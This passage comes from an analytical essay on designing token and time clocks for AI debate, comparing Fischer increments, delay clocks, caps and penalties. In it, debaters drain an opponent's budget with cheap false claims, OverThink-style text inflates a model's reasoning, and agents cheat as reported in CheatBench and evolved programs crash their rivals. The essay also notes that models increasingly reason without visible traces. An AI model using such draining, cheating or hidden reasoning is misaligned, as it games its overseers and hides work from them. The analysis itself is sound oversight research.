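Companies' own controls can also miss their targets. Google warns that its older token budgets may "overflow or underflow". A developer reported in *thinkingLevel*, a post on Google's forum, that Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes used about 64,000 reasoning tokens on simple requests at the "low" setting and returned no visible answer. This single report, about requests that involved web search, doesn't show how common the problem is. But a debater that failed this way could use up its whole budget in one turn.

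Judging elapsed time may be harder than counting tokens, because the same number of tokens can take very different times to generate. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that language models could relate token counts to elapsed time, though some did this much better than others. Newer models may have improved. Organisers can show each debater its remaining time, as chess software does for an engine, so they don't have to rely on this ability.

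Training under a clock would give a debater a stronger incentive to pace itself than an instruction alone. If it lost debates by running out of budget, training would reward it for learning how long its reasoning usually takes. None of the measurements of Qwen3, Gemini or Claude covers a model trained this way, so they probably understate how well a debater could learn to use a clock.

### How accuracy changes with the budget

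For most models in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then began to level off. On some tasks, more reasoning made certain models less accurate. The best budget differed so much between models and tasks that no single number suited all of them.

Very small budgets can give misleading results because a model may fail only by running out of tokens before it answers. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) reran its tests with total limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens and marked unfinished responses as wrong. At 1,024 tokens, the original models left 78% to 100% of their responses unfinished, depending on the model and test. An honest debater on such a short budget would lose mostly on time, so the result would be a poor measure of the strength of its case.

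A fixed budget also affects easy and hard questions differently. In *StartLux-Decision*, training one model with a soft budget of 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on problems where it had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but lowered it by 5.9 points on problems where it had used 2,048 to 4,095. This supports letting debaters save tokens on easy points and use them on harder ones, as a base budget or a Fischer increment allows.

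*Conformal Thinking* (2026) replaces a single budget with two stopping rules. The model stops when it is confident enough in its answer or when it seems unlikely to solve the problem. The first rule risks a wrong answer and the second risks giving up too soon, so the researchers use example problems to set thresholds that keep the error rate below a chosen target.

The second rule could help Alice when Bob has hidden a false step among a thousand others. She could stop searching and keep her remaining tokens for points she can answer. She still couldn't show the judge where the error was, and Bob would have an incentive to make his weak points look unsolvable.

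### Text that makes an opponent reason for longer

A debater has to read text written by an opponent who wants the debater to run out of budget. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and Naseh, 2025) showed that somebody who controls part of what a reasoning model reads can make it reason for much longer. On three sets of questions, reasoning tokens rose by factors of 12, 13 and 46. The models still gave correct answers, so a user who saw only the answers might not notice the extra reasoning. The researchers tested several defences and found models difficult to protect.

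This makes draining more dangerous if the clock counts private reasoning. Suppose Alice normally uses 500 reasoning tokens before each reply. A twelvefold increase would bring that to 6,000, even if Bob had added only a few lines. In the earlier comparison between making and refuting a claim, r grows while c hardly changes. If the clock counts only visible text, the extra reasoning doesn't use up Alice's budget, but the developer still has to pay for it.

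Kumar and colleagues studied applications that read outside material, such as chatbots and coding agents, not debates. In a debate, the judge also reads Bob's text and might notice a passage unrelated to the update. But a difficult, relevant argument could have a similar effect without looking suspicious, and Alice can't ignore every hard argument.

The organisers could limit the damage by capping private reasoning in each turn. If they forced it to stop at 3,000 tokens, Alice could use no more than that on one passage and would still be able to write her reply. The levelling off in the coding experiments suggests that such a cap would often do little harm, although an honest side with one very difficult point to check might need more. An increment would help only a little, since a credit of 500 tokens would not cover one turn at the cap.

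### Tokens, seconds and unwritten reasoning

Chess programmers have also had to choose between measuring time and measuring work. Stockfish's "nodestime" option limits the engine by the number of positions it searches instead of the seconds it takes. At 100 positions per millisecond, a three-minute clock becomes a budget of 18 million positions. A slower computer gets the same budget but takes longer to use it, which is useful when programmers compare two versions of an engine.

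Seconds can be a poor measure of work even on one machine. In *PR1195*, a design note for Leela Chess Zero, the engine aims to have a similar number of positions in its search before every move. But the number it searches per second changes during the game, so it has to keep updating its estimate of that rate. It also limits any one move to 30% of the available time.

A language model's budget can be counted in tokens, much as a chess engine's can be counted in positions. In 60 seconds, a debater running at 50 tokens per second can generate 3,000 tokens, while one running at 200 can generate 12,000. A budget of 3,000 tokens gives both the same room to reason. Under a time limit, a company could also gain extra reasoning by running many copies of its debater at once. A token budget prevents this if it counts the tokens from every copy.

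Larger models usually do more computation per token, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A token budget is therefore fairest when both debaters are copies of one model with the same settings. If the debate also has a limit in seconds, that limit should be generous enough for the slower machine.

Even a complete token count misses some thinking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A debater with more of this ability could think more than its opponent with the same number of tokens.

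## A token clock for debate, worked through under each rule

In the debate over the software update, suppose Alice and Bob each start with a base budget of 4,000 tokens and receive an allowance of 300 for every turn, including the first. Each takes ten turns. Alice speaks first in every round, so Bob has the last word. Either side can write at most:

4,000 + 10 × 300 = 7,000 tokens

These numbers are illustrative. The judge might have to read 14,000 tokens, many times the 900 words that Khan and colleagues allowed. The clock counts only visible argument, and a separate cap limits private reasoning to 3,000 tokens a turn.

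The allowance can work as a Fischer increment or as the part of each turn that a delay clock doesn't count. Both can be compared with two simpler rules that have the same total: a cap of 700 tokens on every turn, and a single budget of 7,000 tokens with no allowance.

### Saving for the last word

Suppose Bob writes only 50 tokens in each of his first nine turns, or 450 in all. With a Fischer increment, he keeps everything he didn't use, so his tenth turn can contain:

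7,000 − 450 = 6,550 tokens

On a delay clock, his short turns don't use any of his base budget, but he loses the 250 tokens he leaves unused in each allowance. On his last turn he can spend 4,300 tokens, which is the full base budget of 4,000 plus that turn's allowance of 300. Under the equal cap, he can spend only 700.

If a claim takes 100 tokens, Bob can end the debate with 65 unanswerable claims under Fischer's rule, 43 with a delay and seven with the cap. It is unclear how much this would sway a judge, because experiments on the last speaker's advantage have produced conflicting results.

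A single budget would leave Bob the same 6,550 tokens as the increment. The rules differ at the start, when Alice could spend all 7,000 tokens on her opening under a single budget but only 4,300 with an increment. The increment therefore keeps careless debaters from spending all their tokens early, but it doesn't stop patient ones from hoarding them.

Honest debaters need some freedom to save tokens for later turns. If Alice needs 1,500 tokens to explain her main test result, the equal cap forces her to spread the explanation over three turns. A delay clock lets her give it in one turn, even after several short ones, so at these settings it hardly restricts honest debaters.

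### Filler turns

A filler turn such as "my earlier point stands" uses about five tokens. With an increment, Bob's balance rises by 295. With a delay it stays the same, and with a single budget it falls by five. Under the equal cap, he loses the 695 tokens he didn't use.

The ten-turn limit removes most of the reward for filler, even under Fischer's rule. Bob gets ten allowances whatever he writes, so a filler turn earns him no more than a real one and uses up one of his ten chances to make his case.

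Without a turn cap, Fischer's rule would leave Bob with 33,800 tokens for his next turn after 100 filler turns. On a delay clock his balance would not grow, but he could write 300 free tokens each turn, or 30,000 over 100 turns, and still have his whole base budget. The equal cap would let him write 70,000 tokens over the same 100 turns. Only the single budget ends the debate by itself, and that could take 1,400 turns of five tokens each.

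Game-playing agents sometimes make pointless moves. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, that often moved a piece back and forth between two squares to threaten a weaker one. The game already limits such repetition, and players earn no credit for taking a turn. The researchers still gave the agent a stricter limit. They also gave it an input that understated the time left before a draw, so that it would attack sooner.

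Debate organisers could require at least 200 tokens a turn. Bob would then have to use at least 1,800 tokens on his first nine turns, which would leave up to 5,200 for the tenth under Fischer's rule. He could still save most of his budget for the end, and the judge would have to read more padding.

### Draining

Suppose each of Bob's claims takes 100 tokens to make and 500 to refute. With 7,000 tokens each, Bob can make 70 claims and Alice can refute 14. She would need 35,000 tokens to refute them all.

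A larger allowance leaves this five-to-one ratio unchanged but increases the number of unanswered claims. With 600 tokens a turn instead of 300, each side would have 10,000 tokens, enough for Bob to make 100 claims and Alice to refute 20. The number left unanswered would rise from 56 to 80.

The equal cap is worse for Alice if each refutation has to fit into one turn. A turn of 700 tokens holds one refutation and leaves 200 tokens that she can't carry forward. She could make only ten refutations, while Bob could still make seven claims every turn.

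### Top-ups, hourglasses and penalties

With a top-up to a minimum of 300 tokens, Bob would receive no credit for his nine short turns and have 3,550 tokens left, less than on a delay clock. However, the rule rewards using tokens early. A debater who writes 400 tokens in every turn never qualifies for a top-up and uses 4,000 in total. One who uses all 4,000 in the first turn gets 300 more in each of the other nine, for a total of 6,700.

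Top-ups also favour short claims over refutations, because a 300-token top-up is enough for three of Bob's claims but not for one complete refutation. Over the whole debate, Bob could make 67 claims, while Alice could complete only eight refutations, or 13 if she split some across turns.

Debate software would have to define whether the credit is a fixed amount or a top-up to the minimum. Optimism's specification describes a flat credit for a clock below the minimum, while Optimism's reference page says the clock goes up to the minimum. With a minimum of 300, a flat credit of 300 would turn a balance of 299 into 599 but leave a balance of 300 unchanged, so a debater would gain by dropping just below the minimum.

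An hourglass clock adds the tokens each side spends to the other side's balance, so nine short turns would leave Bob with 3,550 tokens plus as many as Alice had written. Each time she refutes a claim, a net 400 tokens move from her balance to his. Ignoring her opening statement, nine such exchanges would leave her with 400 tokens and Bob with 7,600 for his final turn. The hourglass also does little to save the judge's time. If both sides spent their whole balance every turn, they would write 156,000 tokens in 20 turns.

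A penalty rule lets a debater exceed its budget but reduces its training reward for doing so. Suppose a win is worth 1, the first 7,000 tokens carry no penalty, and every further 100 reduce the reward by 0.01. An extra 2,000 tokens would then be worth writing if they raised the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues set the reward as the share of eight separate judge verdicts that favour the debater. With that reward, one more favourable verdict would offset the penalty for an overrun of up to 1,250 tokens.

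The table assumes ten turns and refutations that fit into a single turn.

| Rule | Most one side can write | Saving: available for turn ten after nine turns of 50 | Filler: effect of a five-token turn | Draining: claims or refutations one side can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 700 a turn | 7,000 | 700 | Gives up 695 tokens | 70 or 10 |
| Single budget of 7,000 | 7,000 | 6,550 | Balance falls by 5 | 70 or 14 |
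| Fischer increment | 7,000 | 6,550 | Balance rises by 295 | 70 or 14 |
| Delay clock | 7,000 | 4,300 | No change | 70 or 14 |
| Top-up to 300 | 6,700 | 3,550 | Balance falls by 5, or no change once top-ups begin | 67 or 8 |
| Hourglass | Depends on the opponent | 3,550 plus all the opponent has written | 5 tokens go to the opponent | Each refuted claim moves 400 tokens to its maker |
| Deduction above 7,000 | No fixed limit | 6,550, then more at a price | Balance falls by 5 | 70 or 14 before deductions |

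Waiting is not in the table because silence uses no tokens under any of these rules.

### What a deadline in seconds adds

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty software. Its researchers limited how much processor time each program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping didn't count toward the limit. On a token clock, Bob could likewise do nothing and wait for midnight.

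Adding a clock that counts seconds prevents this. Each side can generate at most 7,000 visible tokens and 30,000 private ones, which takes just over 12 minutes at 50 tokens a second. A limit of 15 minutes a side therefore gives an honest debater some margin and ends the debate within half an hour. If the debate starts at 11 p.m. and the judge needs 15 minutes, the verdict arrives by 11:45. Bob can still stay silent for 15 minutes, but he gains nothing by it.

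Each side needs its own limit, because Bob could use up most of a shared timer. According to L2BEAT, this is why blockchain disputes with several rounds use two clocks, while those with a single round usually have one global timer.

Models may also need help with the second clock. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of AI agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. The clock deducted the time each message would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only the total time at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When they also saw the remaining time at every turn, they reached 97 deals. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a deadline, at least 98% of negotiations ended in a deal.

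The agents could therefore negotiate but often failed to finish on time, even with a countdown. Newer models may do better, and training under a clock would probably help. Until then, tokens and turns should be the main limits, and the limit in seconds should be loose enough that an honest debater rarely reaches it.

### When the budget reaches zero

The simplest rule is that a side that runs out of tokens loses, as in chess. FIDE makes an exception when the opponent could never deliver checkmate, which an arbiter can determine by looking at the pieces. To apply the same exception when Bob's opponent runs out, a debate judge would have to decide that Bob could never win the argument, which is close to deciding the debate itself.

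Forfeiture also gives players a reason to interfere with the clock. In ChessBase's *Knocking down pieces in time trouble*, an arbiter describes a player who, to avoid losing on time, paused her clock without a valid reason. Debate software should not let either debater pause the clock.

Declaring a draw when a clock reaches zero would be gentler, but it would suit Bob, as a draw for repeated arguments would. There is also weak evidence against allowing draws in training. Kenton and colleagues allowed them in early experiments and got results similar to or worse than those from training without a critic.

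Under the silence rule, a side that runs out stops writing, and the judge decides from what both sides have already said. With a Fischer increment or a delay clock, the silence lasts only until that side's next turn, when it gets another 300 tokens. That wouldn't be enough for Alice to write a full refutation, but she could point to a flaw. With a single budget, she would have to stay silent for the rest of the debate. If she ran out after six turns and Bob had used 200 tokens in each of his, he could write another 5,800 without a reply, so the organisers would need to limit him to one short closing turn.

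The judge also must not treat silence as agreement. In Optimism's disputes, an unanswered claim stands once time runs out, which is safe for a computation if honest players have had enough time to respond. In an AI debate, the same rule would make Alice forfeit every point she hadn't reached.

A deduction lets a debater who runs out of tokens finish her answer, and it doesn't affect the verdict. Kenton and colleagues used a proportional penalty for extra words, but they replaced a debater's whole reward with −1 for leaving out the required private reasoning. The harsher penalty makes sense for a mistake that is entirely the debater's own. Running out of tokens can be partly the opponent's fault, so a proportional deduction is fairer.

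The organisers can also combine these rules. Under Play Scrabble's *timer overtime rules*, a game has 25 minutes plus ten minutes of overtime, and a player who enters overtime loses ten points. A debater could similarly have 1,000 tokens of overtime, enough for two refutations, and lose 0.1 in training reward for entering it. Once the overtime ran out, the silence rule would apply.

### How a debater learns to win on time

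Suppose Bob can either argue his case or try to exhaust Alice. Let w be his chance of winning if he argues, q the chance that Alice runs out if he drains her budget, and v his chance of winning if he tries this and she doesn't run out. When running out means losing, draining gives him the better chance if:

q + (1 − q)·v > w

If w is 30% and v is 10%, draining improves Bob's chance of winning if Alice runs out of time in more than about 22% of debates. If Bob's case is weaker, with w at 10% and v at 5%, the threshold falls to about 5%. The side with the worse case therefore has more to gain from draining. Training rewards a win on time as much as a win on the argument, so it will reinforce whichever tactic wins.

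Alice can avoid a forfeit by keeping some tokens in reserve, but she makes one fewer refutation for every 500 tokens she leaves unused.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes a similar case from a 1997 programming contest at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs that played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One program had evolved to make a move extremely far from the other moves. Opposing programs tried to store a board big enough to include it, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The evolved program won many games this way without playing well.

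Current AI agents also often try to win in unintended ways. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to win a chess or Go game from a favourable position and left a clue showing how to get help from a game engine. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to use the engine, whereas GPT-6 Sol did in 82% of games and Grok 4.7 in all of them. Reminders not to cheat often reduced cheating across the benchmark but didn't reliably prevent it. These games did not test clocks, and winning on time, unlike using the engine, would not break a rule.

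Instructions are unlikely to hold during training either. When Kenton and colleagues told a solver to give wrong answers, training on the judge's verdicts brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. Training could equally override an instruction not to stall.

The silence rule weakens Bob's incentive to exhaust Alice's budget because he still has to persuade the judge after she runs out of tokens. To check whether he is learning to exhaust it anyway, developers could adapt another of Kenton and colleagues' methods, which pairs one debater with earlier and later versions of its opponent. If later versions of Bob make the same Alice run out more often but win no more of the debates she finishes, he is learning to use up her tokens rather than to argue better.

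### Limiting the last turn

A cap of 700 tokens on Bob's final turn would stop him from using 6,550 there. He could instead save for his ninth turn, when he would have 6,300 under Fischer's rule. Alice would then have one turn left to reply. If she had written 500 tokens in each of her first nine turns, she would have 2,500 left, enough for five refutations. The cap shouldn't apply to her tenth turn, or she could use only 700 tokens to answer Bob's 6,300.

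A ceiling of 1,400 tokens on every turn would be simpler. Alice could still give her 1,500-token explanation with a little trimming, and Bob could fit no more than 14 claims into one turn. The ceiling would still let debaters save some tokens for later turns, but it would prevent the most extreme uses of those savings. It wouldn't change the total number of claims or refutations that either side can make within its budget.

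### Arguing one claim at a time

If the judge needs to settle only one of Bob's claims, Alice can use 500 tokens to rebut a false one and ignore the rest. This works when a single error is enough to defeat his case, but not when each of his claims would show on its own that the update is safe.

Picking a claim at random, as Li and colleagues propose, also works when Bob's case depends on many claims together. Suppose he lists 70 earlier updates with the same feature, says that none did harm, and concludes that most such updates are safe. If most of the 70 did harm, five random picks have less than a 1 in 32 chance of missing every false claim. Alice would need few tokens in the debate, though checking each pick would still take private reasoning.

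Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and they expect this to make training more stable than a protocol in which Alice's best reply depends on Bob's behaviour. But if Alice picks a claim that Bob has wrongly vouched for, he loses even if the mistake was honest, so he would have to leave out any update he wasn't sure about.

A dishonest debater can still split an easy question into subproblems that nobody can solve, a difficulty Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. Practical evidence is also scarce so far. They list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as little checking by the judge as their proofs predict.

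### Giving the sides different budgets

To let Alice answer every claim without lengthening the debate, the organisers could split the same 14,000 tokens five to one in her favour. Bob would get about 2,333 tokens, enough for 23 claims, and Alice would get about 11,667, enough to refute all 23.

However, Alice could use the same tokens to make 116 claims of her own, of which Bob could refute only four. The unequal split therefore works only if the rules restrict her to answering him and the organisers know in advance which side will need more tokens. Kenton and colleagues' critic, for example, needed a tight limit rather than extra room.

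### Charging the side that caused the cost

An ordinary token clock works like the trial schedule published by the Wyoming State Bar, in which whoever has the floor uses up their own budget. The alternative is to deduct Alice's refutations of Bob's false claims from Bob's budget. If the judge always rules correctly, each false claim uses 600 of Bob's tokens, 100 to make it and 500 for Alice's reply, so he has enough for 11. If the judge wrongly sides with Bob a fifth of the time, a false claim uses an average of 500 of his tokens and 100 of Alice's.

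| Rule | False claims Bob can afford | Claims Alice can refute | Cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clock | 70 | 14 | 7,000 |
| Budgets in a ratio of five to one | 23 | 23 | 11,500 |
| Both sides share the cost of refutations equally | 20 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Loser pays, judge wrong a fifth of the time | 14 | 14 | 1,400 on average |
| Loser pays, judge always right | 11 | 11 | 0 |

With these token amounts, draining takes more from Bob than from Alice unless the judge wrongly sides with him in at least 60% of disputes. The rule also discourages her from challenging true claims. If the judge wrongly accepts a fifth of those challenges, each one takes an average of 400 tokens from her and only 100 from Bob, not counting what he used on the claim.

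Bob could still make claims when he had too few tokens left to cover the replies. To prevent this, the organisers could set aside 500 of his tokens with each claim and return them if the claim stood, much like Optimism's deposits. Optimism also returns every deposit if its operators invalidate a dispute, and a debate could do the same if the judge could not rule.

Courts offer some evidence that deducting time from the side that loses an objection can work. The American judge Nathaniel Gorton deducts the time spent on an objection from the loser's allotment, or splits it between the sides if there is no clear loser, and reports no stalling or other gaming. In *Jackson-Shakespeare v. Presbyterian Hospital*, the court instead gave each side 15 hours and left objections off the clock, with a warning for lawyers who abused this. Lawyers have reputations to protect and may appear before the same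 judge again, so their restraint is weak evidence of how AI debaters trained only to win would behave.

Deducting a refutation's tokens from the loser's budget still requires a ruling on every disputed claim. Splitting them equally between the debaters avoids the rulings. Each claim then uses 350 of Bob's tokens and 250 of Alice's, so he can no longer drain her budget faster than his own. But Alice could write needlessly long refutations to use up his tokens, so the organisers would have to limit the shared tokens to, say, 500 per claim.
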